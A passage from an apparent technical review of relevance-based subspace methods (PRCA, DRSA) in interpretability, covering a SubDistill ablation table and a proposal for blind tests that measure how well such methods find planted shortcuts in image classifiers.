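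But the change also makes PRCA less suited to its original purpose, because variation along a direction now raises its score even if the direction doesn't affect the model's output. In the shifted two-neuron example, where the output depends only on the second neuron, centring makes the first matrix zero. The second matrix gives the first neuron a value of 6, and the third matrix gives the second neuron the same value, so the modified method can't distinguish between the two neurons.

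SubDistill usually produced more accurate students than the methods they compared it with. This included a test in which both teacher and student used transformer architectures, where it reached 90.8% on trucks against 87.6% for the best alternative. To find out how much PRCA contributed, they replaced its subspace with one from PCA or a random one, leaving everything else the same. They did this for two pairs of convolutional networks, but not for the transformers:

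| Student accuracy (%) | Modified PRCA | PCA | Random | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 94.7 | 94.3 | 94.6 | ±0.5 |
| Insects | 85.3 | 84.9 | 84.2 | ±0.7 |
| People | 60.9 | 59.3 | 57.7 | ±1.9 |
| Wading birds | 96.8 | 96.5 | 96.0 | ±0.5 |
| Trucks | 89.1 | 88.9 | 86.3 | ±1.5 |
| Domestic cats | 73.1 | 75.1 | 71.7 | ±1.3 |

On average, modified PRCA beat PCA by less than 0.2 points. The only difference larger than the error was on cats, and it favoured PCA. Without the step that centres the student's activations, scores fell by 6.5 points on average, so SubDistill's success is little evidence for choosing directions by relevance. PCA may have done well because it probably used only activations from the chosen classes, which would already focus it on the task. In the distillation paper, Chormai and colleagues suggest adjusting $\beta$ for each task, and they leave text and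 medical models to future work.

### Flaws nobody has found yet

In the watermark case, earlier researchers had identified the network, the class and the artefact. Danek and Ramaswamy likewise chose classes they knew had many watermarks, and the researchers who studied the redrawn heatmaps had made the alterations themselves. These cases can show that a subspace was useful for a known problem, but not how often DRSA would find an unknown flaw or how often people would mistake a valid subspace for a spurious one.

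The search would also be much larger. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so four subspaces per class at a single layer would mean inspecting 4,000 subspaces. In a fairer test, researchers would plant shortcuts in some classes of a network and give the heatmaps to people who don't know which classes those are. Counting the shortcuts they find and the valid subspaces they wrongly reject would give detection and false-alarm rates, which the case studies can't provide.
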